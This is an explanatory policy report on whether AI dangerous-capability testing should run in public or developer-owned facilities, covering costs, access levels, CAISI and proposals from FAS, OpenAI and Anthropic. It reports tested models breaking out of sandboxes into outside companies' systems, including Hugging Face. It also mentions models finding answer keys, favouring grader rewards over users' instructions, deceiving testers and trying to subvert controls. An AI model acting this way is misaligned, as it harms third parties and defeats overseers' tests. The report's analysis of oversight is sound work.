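# Public or developer-owned facilities for testing advanced AI

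## What it takes to test an advanced AI model, and who supplies it now

Companies that build advanced AI models, and a few governments, test these models for dangerous abilities. Testers worry most about abilities such as breaking into computer networks and helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A test done before the public can use the model is called a pre-deployment test. It needs computing power (compute), a closed environment for the model to act in, test questions the model has not seen, skilled staff and access to the model.

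People disagree about who should own and run the facilities for testing advanced AI. Some want a shared public facility, where several users can use government-owned or government-funded test equipment under published rules. Others would keep testing in developer-owned facilities, which belong to the company whose model is being tested. Some proposals would divide the work among developers, the state and third-party evaluators, which are companies or non-profits that are neither the developer nor the government.

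### One test from start to finish

Suppose that a company has finished training a model, and that a tester wants to know whether it could break into a business's network.

The company first has to make the model available. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers therefore tend to keep the weights on their own servers and let the tester send requests over a network connection. The two sides also have to agree on which version to test. The public version has safeguards, meaning training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. If that version refuses to attack a network during a test, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's ability to carry out the attack. For this reason, developers frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards,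 according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's AI testing body.

Testing also depends on how much of the model the tester can see. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights.

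If the model fails to get into the network, a tester with black-box access knows how many attempts failed and can try other instructions. Gray-box access might let the tester see signals inside the model that hint at whether it found the way in but didn't use it. With white-box access, the tester can retrain the model on a few hacking examples and run the test again. If the score jumps, the model probably already had the ability and the first test missed it.

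*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier works that differ on how much access testers need. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for many rigorous audits. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation, sets open-ended query access, a form of black-box access, as its minimum and access to internals as the ideal.

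The level of access and the place of the test are separate choices, so an argument for deeper access doesn't by itself justify a public facility. A developer can provide white-box access without giving the weights away, by letting testers run their own programs on the weights in the developer's building, under its guards. A government could hold a copy of the weights on its own machines and still limit a given tester to asking the model questions and reading its answers.

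Once the model is available, testers load the tasks. A hacking test might use a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for tests, along with instructions and a target such as a hidden file. A chemistry test might use expert questions with an answer key. Specialists have to write both kinds. Some questions must also stay secret, because developers train models on a great deal of public text, and a model whose training data included the answers will score better than its ability warrants. Testers therefore hold some questions back as a "held-out test set". In practice, they mix secret and public material. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with its rivals on nine widely used public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and one internal test, according to the May 2026 article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The public benchmarks ranged from cybersecurity to abstract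 reasoning. The internal test, PortBench, required the model to move command-line tools from one programming language to another.

The model then works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next one. Current models can do this for hours. The test takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching real systems. It requires expensive AI chips to run the model and, at the same time, ordinary servers to run the simulated network. Each repeat adds to the cost, but testers can learn little from a single run because a model may fail nine times and break in on the tenth. They also need to be able to change the set-up and run the test again when they notice something odd. AEF-1 therefore lists compute for repeated and exploratory testing, and enough time to do it, among the conditions of a credible evaluation. The sandbox must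 also be secure. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

The next step is to score the results. A program can score some of them, such as whether the model read a hidden file, but an expert has to judge others, such as whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Staff also need to read the logs, because a model can reach the right answer in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, for instance by finding the answer key. Compute cannot entirely replace staff for this work.

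Finally, someone decides whether the result goes to the developer alone, to a government, to a few researchers or to everyone. Withholding part of it can be reasonable, because a detailed account of a working attack is useful to attackers. Protecting sales from a bad score is a less defensible reason.

### Five roles inside "ownership"

A call for the public to "own" AI testing could refer to any of five roles in the test just described: owning the equipment, operating it, paying for it, choosing the tests and deciding what to publish. A single company often holds all five. The table gives three possible arrangements, though actual contracts vary.

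| Role | Developer's internal test | Private evaluator using a developer's free credits | Test at a shared public facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the equipment | Developer or its cloud supplier | Developer or its cloud supplier | Government |
| Operates it | Developer | Developer runs the model, evaluator runs the tests | Contractor or university |
| Pays | Developer | Developer for compute, a foundation for staff | Taxpayers, or users through fees |
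| Chooses the tests | Developer | Evaluator | Government agency or user |
| Decides what to publish | Developer | Evaluator, within its contract | Government agency or user |

Adan and colleagues draw a coarser distinction, between authority over a test's design (what to test, how to score it, who writes up the findings) and authority over its infrastructure (compute, data, funding and model access). Their main example is a joint test of AI agents that an international network of government AI safety institutes carried out in 2025. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for it, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and did the main testing and analysis. Kenyan staff co-authored the resulting report, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The European Union's AI Office,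 by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and found that those with control over design but not infrastructure were at most partly independent. This is true almost by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and an evaluator without secure access to machines lacks that ability. The projects also dealt with African languages, institutions and users, which is quite different from testing an unreleased model's hacking abilities. But one of their coding choices applies well to such tests. They treat a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls, and a provider's free credits as something it only partly controls, because the provider can withdraw them at any time. Two evaluators with the same budget and machines may therefore differ a good deal in what they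 can safely plan.

### Who supplies what today

Developers supply more of what testing requires than anyone else. They have the weights, the chips and the engineers who know the model, and they can run internal tests without permission or outside money. Adan and colleagues judge that the infrastructure for rigorous evaluation is largely controlled by the organizations being evaluated, or by institutions in a small number of well-resourced countries. US policy has left this control with developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

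Third-party evaluators supply their own tasks, methods and staff, and borrow much of what else they need. Some developers offer them credits toward the cost of using a model. The developer still decides who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to work reviewed by Adan and colleagues. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so evaluators have white-box access from the first day and need only the machines to run the model on.

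The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart, which gets $10 million a year. That would put the UK budget at around $80 million. UK AISI was one of the institutes that ran the models in the 2025 agent exercise. Shortly before August 2026, it warned in a test report of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

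The American center has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a report that year by SSTI, a US organization that follows science and technology policy. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "super intelligence". By October 12 the press was using the center's current name, for example in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's web page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The agreements of May 2026 and the assessments from that summer still carry the name CAISI.

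CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover joint research and let the government test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force, whose members include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

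By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests done after release, because NIST's announcement mentions assessments both before and after release and does not split the figure. NIST also does not specify whose machines ran the models. The announcement does show that developers supply the model, often with its safeguards off, and that the government supplies evaluators and, where needed, secure surroundings.

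CAISI can test an open-weight model without any agreement. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on June 16, 2026. The result is a slightly odd pattern of dependence, in which a US agency needs the consent of American companies to examine their best models and can examine a Chinese competitor's whenever it has the staff and the chips. (CAISI has since stopped publishing its research.)

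A second federal channel opened on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days for two jobs. They were to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. They were also to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company could do three things:

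- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

The order's wording places the 30 days before even the trusted partners get the model, though news reports, including 高's, often describe them as a review before public release. The window was down from 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). Such partners already existed in practice. R&D World also reports that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, which used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or clearance for new models.

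Trump's order is specific about only one of the five roles: federal agencies choose the tests, which are secret. The assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not settle whose equipment the tests run on, and its only provision on funding is the usual one that Congress must appropriate the money. NIST has a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. That fits CAISI's remit, which is to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is harder to reconcile with the May agreements, which provide for classified testing, and the public documents do not fully explain how CAISI and the NSA divide that work.

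A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the agencies had finished the framework on time, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not released the text on September 10, so most of what outsiders know comes from a meeting on August 4, when representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. 高 reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another session to settle details, which leaves some doubt about how final the framework was. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work jointly.

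It is debatable how voluntary the framework is. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in Yicai that it amounts to soft compliance, because a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. In June, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. These cases give Ji's view some indirect support. Neither involved a refusal to test, but a company considering one would surely have both in mind. Open-weight models are outside the framework for now, as administration advisers told the companies at the August meeting.

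## The case for a shared public test facility

Advocates of a shared public facility argue that the companies that could pay for good tests of AI models will spend too little on them, because the tests also help many people who did not pay. They add that one facility would make scores comparable, that some tests need classified data, and that a developer should not judge its own product.

### Why companies might underfund tests

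Economists call something a public good if its supplier cannot stop anyone from benefiting and one person's use leaves just as much for others. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) gives scientific knowledge as an example. Universities produce it, other people turn it into drugs and products, and the universities see little of the money. A trustworthy test result works much the same way. If a tester establishes that a model can break into hospital networks, then hospitals, insurers, regulators and rival developers can all act on the finding, whether or not they helped pay for it.

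Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument into equations. They write a model's test score, s, as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from leaked answers, for example), ε is random error and B is the validity of the test. When B falls, the random part grows and the score reveals less about q. And B does fall. A question separates strong models from weak ones only while its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, so each new generation of models uses up part of the test. Esposito and Zhang assume that replacements get more expensive at an increasing rate, because fewer and fewer experts can write a question that the best models still get wrong.

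They support this assumption with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium for routine tasks was close to zero. That fits the claim that hard questions are expensive, although micro1's business is supplying such experts, and pay data cannot show whether anyone is spending too little on them.

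The underfunding result comes from comparing a government with a company. A government that counts everyone's benefit should keep spending on tests until an extra dollar brings society only a dollar of benefit. A company captures only a fraction of the benefit, which Esposito and Zhang call α, so it stops sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that spending I million dollars on tests is worth 20√I million dollars to society. The best amount to spend is then $100 million. A company that captures half the benefit would spend $25 million, and one that captures nine-tenths would spend $81 million.

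A lot depends on α, which nobody has measured. Esposito and Zhang plausibly assume that it is below 1, and they list its actual value as an open question. A developer that wins cautious customers by testing well might capture much of the benefit.

This argument also doesn't show that a government needs to own the chips used for testing. Published findings are a public good, but chips are not, because a chip running one company's test cannot run another's at the same time and its operator can easily turn users away. A government could pay experts to write tests and publish the results without owning any processors. A public facility that keeps its results private, as CAISI now does, supplies much less of the public good than its advocates have in mind. Esposito and Zhang want governments to found or expand evaluation institutes modeled on NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with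 legal protection from the companies they test. They don't want benchmarks to be either fully public or fully private.

### Common rules, classified data and outside judges

Two honest developers can publish scores that aren't comparable because they test differently. If a model breaks into a test network in one run out of ten, a developer that allows one attempt per test will report a success rate of about 10 percent. A developer that allows ten attempts per test and counts any success will report about 65 percent. A shared facility could give every model the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same amount of time.

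A shared public facility for testing AI would resemble government crash testing of cars. ABC News describes how the US road safety agency puts crash test dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Buyers don't have to wonder whether a manufacturer made its own test easier. However, common rules could provide much of the same assurance for AI tests in developers' own buildings, as long as an outsider checked that every developer followed them.

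The need for classified data is a stronger argument for government equipment. To find out whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, a tester needs questions and answers about nuclear weapon design, which the government will not give to a company's ordinary staff. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit that publishes policy proposals, uses this example in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo on enlarging CAISI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in its summary of the memo, which has the same title, that the Commerce Department cannot originate top-secret work. For that, CAISI would need rooms and computers belonging to the Energy or Defense departments. The argument therefore supports a government-owned facility for some tests, but gives little support to one that is open to many users.

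Developer-owned testing also lets companies judge themselves. In Esposito and Zhang's equations, a company that profits from a high score can improve its model, tune the model to the test, or try to influence which questions count. The third option becomes more profitable as more money and regulation depend on the score. A company can influence the questions without falsifying results, by emphasizing the abilities its model is good at, leaving out those it is bad at, and retiring tests that have become embarrassing.

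This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the tests and decide what to publish. It is a weaker reason for someone else to own the machines, since a developer can supply chips for a test that it did not design and whose results it cannot suppress. A public tester also answers to officials, who may prefer certain findings.

### The plan for an enlarged CAISI

The FAS memo, written by a part-time policy fellow, is the most detailed plan for a public facility of this kind. Its contents suggest that it dates from the summer or early autumn of 2025, before Trump's 2026 order on classified cyber tests. It uses the name CAISI, which the commerce secretary announced on June 3, 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It also gives a "mid-2025" budget figure and estimates that a fully working center would take more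 than 18 months and be ready by early 2027.

The new center, called CAISI+, would stay within the Commerce Department. It would test advanced models for dangerous abilities, warn the president and the National Security Council in an emergency, and pay for research on making AI reliable. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. The author estimates it would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

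The computing cluster is surprisingly small. It would have 128 to 512 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, a range that the author takes from other researchers' work. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The National AI Research Resource pilot, a federal program that shares out government and donated computing among researchers, offers the equivalent of roughly 5,000 GPUs by Nagar and Eaves's estimate. That is about ten times the largest cluster in the FAS plan, so the US public sector is not short of 512 chips. (Whether 512 would still be enough for today's models is another matter.)

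What the government lacks, in the author's view, is a place where it can safely hold a company's weights. The plan therefore has two parts:

- a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by foreign states, for sensitive tests and for tests that need the weights;
- overflow capacity at the Energy Department's national laboratories, for less sensitive ones.

CAISI+ would borrow classified computers from the same laboratories until the core is ready. Construction would not start until 12 to 18 months into the program. According to the proposal, the center could not hold model weights at all without a secure cluster, which would severely limit its tests.

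Chips are probably a small part of the cost. If each GPU cost $50,000 installed (an assumption, not a figure from the memo), 512 would cost $25.6 million, about a sixth of the lowest set-up estimate. Security, buildings and staff presumably account for most of the rest.

One detail sits awkwardly with the argument for independence. The author suggests that partnerships with technology companies could offset some of the cost.

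Even the low estimate is far above what CAISI gets. Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces a second $10 million to a federal technology fund in July 2024, but agencies usually have to repay such grants over five years. Running CAISI+ would cost about 7 to 15 times CAISI's current budget each year, and setting it up would cost 15 to 27 times that budget. UK AISI's budget, by contrast, is around $80 million, which already falls within the range for running CAISI+.

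*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* also includes a cheaper plan that would give CAISI $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and only $5 million for compute. The budget has no line for a secure building, which suggests that the US could greatly expand its testing before having to decide whether to build one.

Some politicians want to spend more than that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At a hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told him that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has a section on CAISI.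 The draft includes $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site. Later that month, the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI, so at least one developer wants a stronger public tester. But Congress would still have to appropriate any money that a bill authorizes.

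### A laboratory outside the civil service

More money would not solve every problem, because federal pay rules make it hard to hire AI researchers. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, addresses this difficulty. New PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. The paper proposes a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for and an outside organization runs. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. Such a center can recruit on terms closer to industry's.

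The laboratory would develop ways of measuring AI models, evaluate new ones regularly and examine foreign models for security problems. CAISI would oversee it. FAS describes a small version with dozens of staff that would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

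That comparison probably understates the cost of the full version. It works out at about $186,000 per employee, including all overheads, while *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* allows $342,000 per employee for CAISI staff on federal pay. At that rate, 700 people would cost nearly $240 million, before adding the higher salaries that are the reason for setting up the laboratory. The laboratory would also take time to set up. The Commerce Department needed about 17 months to get from the first notice to a signed contract for its existing cybersecurity center.

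A third proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would avoid that delay by using existing centers. In October 2026, FAS fellow Mingyan (Iris) Liu suggested in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory run the classified cyber tests in Trump's order. A center would run the tests and report whether the model exceeds the classified threshold, with "undetermined" as a possible answer, but the NSA's director would still decide. In the FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu roughly estimates the cost at $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

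Liu argues that these centers have no stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and developers do not fund them. This makes them independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would pay for the tests.

| Body or proposal | Set-up cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now | – | Up to $10 million |
| UK AISI now | – | About $80 million |
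| Larger CAISI (*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*) | None given | $59.2 million |
| CAISI+ (FAS) | $155–275 million | $67–155 million |
| National AI laboratory, small version (FAS) | None given | A few tens of millions |
| National AI laboratory, full version (FAS) | None given | About $130 million, by comparison |
| Classified tests at existing centers (FAS) | $30–75 million in the first year | $20–50 million afterward |

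### Europe's shared facilities

The European Union already has shared public test facilities for AI, although they test a different kind of product. Since 2023 the European Commission and member states have jointly funded four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, at a cost of about €220 million over five years. The networks cover farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. Companies can use them to test nearly finished products in realistic conditions, for example a weeding robot in a field or a diagnostic tool in a hospital.

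These facilities show that several governments can pay for test equipment and open it to many companies. They are weaker evidence for something like CAISI+. A start-up with a weeding robot may have no farm and could not sensibly buy one for a few weeks of tests, but the developers of the most advanced AI models already own far more computing power than FAS wants the government to buy. The European facilities were also not set up to guard the weights of unreleased models or to hold classified questions.

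Europe also shares computing power on a much larger scale. EuroHPC, its joint supercomputer program, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and Nagar and Eaves report that researchers can use the machines for free. Companies can take part if they commit to publishing their results. That condition shows how a public owner can get published findings in return for the use of its equipment, although EuroHPC isn't a test facility.

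### Would one facility save money?

If five developers each built a facility like CAISI+, together they would spend between $775 million and $1.375 billion on set-up and $335–775 million a year on running costs. One shared facility would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, which on these figures is a fifth as much.

No developer would start from nothing, though. The big ones already have chips, servers, engineers and security staff, and they don't need an office to brief the president. Whether a shared facility saves money depends on how much of the cost of a full facility each developer would otherwise have to pay. With five developers, the break-even point is 20 percent, as the table shows for set-up costs.

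| Share of one facility's set-up cost that each developer would otherwise pay | Total for five developers | Effect of building one shared facility instead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $775 million–$1.375 billion | Saves $620 million–$1.1 billion |
| 50% | $388–688 million | Saves $233–413 million |
| 20% | $155–275 million | None |
| 10% | $78–138 million | Costs an extra $78–138 million |

Even this overstates the case for the shared facility, because it assumes that developers would stop paying for whatever the facility provides. They would keep testing models during training, when they need results quickly and can still change the model. Much of the public spending would therefore add to developers' own spending rather than replace it.

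Developers already own chips, but that doesn't settle whether a shared facility would save money, because chips are probably a small part of the cost. Security is likely to be a much larger part. The CAISI+ memo, relying on the consultancy Gladstone AI, holds that neither AI companies' labs nor existing data centers could keep out a determined foreign state. If the law required that level of protection for testing, and developers had no other reason to build it, each would face a large bill and sharing would save a great deal. Without such a law, most developers would probably go on testing with the protection they have, so a shared facility would not save them the cost of building more.

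The test questions are a better candidate for sharing. Esposito and Zhang describe companies that each pay for their own reviewers and attack exercises, solving the same problem separately without pooling the results. Esposito and Zhang think the total cost is enormous but give no figure. They are writing about companies that use AI, but their point applies equally to developers. If five developers each commission a set of expert chemistry questions, together they pay five times for similar work, and owning data centers does not lower the cost of hiring chemists.

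## The case for testing in developers' own facilities

An AI model can do harm before its release. Developers train a model over weeks or months, give it tools while it is still learning, and often let their own staff use it long before customers can. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore argues that a test just before release is not enough. Pre-release tests suit cars and toys because those products mainly endanger the buyer, but a model that can attack networks is a risk as soon as it gains that ability.

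The best argument for leaving test equipment with developers is that only they are present throughout training. The other arguments are more practical. Developers already have the chips and the weights, they know the model, they can change it as soon as they find a fault, and they can afford to pay for testing. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in June 2026 that give the government a role in testing rather than leaving it to developers alone.

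### Tests during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model may use tools for long stretches, so it can misbehave during training. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of this stage after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), classifiers that read the model's internal activity now check every token (a word or piece of a word), and OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

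A public facility would struggle to do the same. Its monitors would have to run on the developer's own training cluster, with white-box access. Otherwise, the developer would have to send out a copy of each new version, which takes time and gives thieves another set of weights to steal. Developers can also save versions during training for outsiders to test later, which works well for research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the models could increasingly favor what their grader would reward over what users had told them to do. But a test of a saved version may come too late to stop a training run that is going wrong.

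However, developers do not always monitor their models, even when they can. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, uses the same incident to argue for giving outsiders access. The problem arose long before the final version of the model, so tests of that version could not have caught it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need the same level of access as employees. The developer would keep its machines, but outsiders could also see what happens on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, adds that embedding evaluators can give them deeper access under stronger security controls.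 GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

OpenAI has started to try this with four outside groups, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A six-week review is far from continuous testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,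 promised in September.

### What developers know, and what they show

A developer usually knows how to get the best performance out of its model. In a post on third-party evaluations, OpenAI explains that an agent's results depend on the test environment and on the surrounding set-up, as well as on the model. An outsider who gives the model poor tools, or lets it lose track of its work, could conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. (An outsider's mistake can also be dangerous in itself: OpenAI describes a misconfigured outside test that let its models reach the public internet.)

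Developers also carry out tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. They summarize their testing in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers several methods. One is a fixed set of tests, which an outsider with access to them and the model could rerun to check the score. OpenAI also monitors models during training and while its own staff use them, and simulates how a model will behave once deployed. To repeat the monitoring, an outsider would need to have been present during the training run or to have the logs of employees' work, which a company has good reason to keep private. Readers of a system card therefore have to trust the developer more when a finding comes from monitoring.

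The people who built a model know it best, but they may share the same blind spots, which is a reason to have outsiders test it too. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's conclusion that no single research team can explore every useful idea for a test. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders looked at deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. These tests supplement the company's own.

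A company can also choose which results to show. Suppose it runs five versions of a hacking test, each with an independent 70 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability. The chance that at least one version misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A company that published only its most reassuring result could usually report a clean test without falsifying anything. Public ownership of test equipment wouldn't prevent this, since the company would still test in private. Requiring developers to give all their results to a regulator would do more to prevent it.

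### Acting on results and paying for tests

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company found preliminary evidence in August 2026 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. An outside tester would have had to report its findings and persuade the company to act on them.

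Developers can also act quickly after release. OpenAI argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so developers should pair tests with a limited, monitored release and be ready to pause or roll it back. The developer is the obvious one to do this when the model runs on its own servers.

But a company that can act at once can also decide not to. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Competition gives the leaders a reason to reject it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org, OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared thresholds and to show that their safeguards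 are adequate at each one before going further.

Fairness is part of the argument about cost. Developers expect to profit from their models, so they, rather than taxpayers, should pay to find out whether the models are dangerous. The sums can be large. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of compute. If a training run used $100 million of compute (a figure chosen for illustration), the monitoring would add about $20 million, twice what Congress allows CAISI for a year.

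Esposito and Zhang's underfunding argument is about what companies choose to spend. A law requiring a certain standard of testing could make developers spend more without using public money, although someone would have to define the standard and check that developers met it. But developers could also pay for tests at a public facility, through fees or a tax. The cost argument is therefore a good reason to make developers pay for testing, but not a reason to let them own the equipment or choose the tester.

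### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework in which developers would test their own models for severe risks and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would also require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would need access to classified computers for this. It could have its own, share those of other agencies, or make an agreement with a commercial provider.

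CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed the safety rules. Separate assessors, certified by CAISI, would periodically examine matters such as security and the use of powerful models inside the company.

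Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes further on enforcement. Its rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Because "self-assessment is not enough", they would also have to start bringing in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

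The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review, including its view of whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay evaluators.

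Anthropic also wants a way to block or deter dangerous releases. It says a government agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might let the agency act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk. One such violation would be a finding by the developer or the independent evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The choice of evaluator would then be very important, because a qualified but lenient one could leave the agency with little to act on.

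In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares outside testing of AI with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which lets aircraft makers certify some of their own work. He would accept either a government agency or government-authorized private organizations as the outside tester. He also grants that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well, which is one of the better reasons to keep developers closely involved.

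| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment? | Developers for their own tests (implied); government or a commercial provider for classified ones | Mostly left open; national laboratories have testbeds for some cyber tests |
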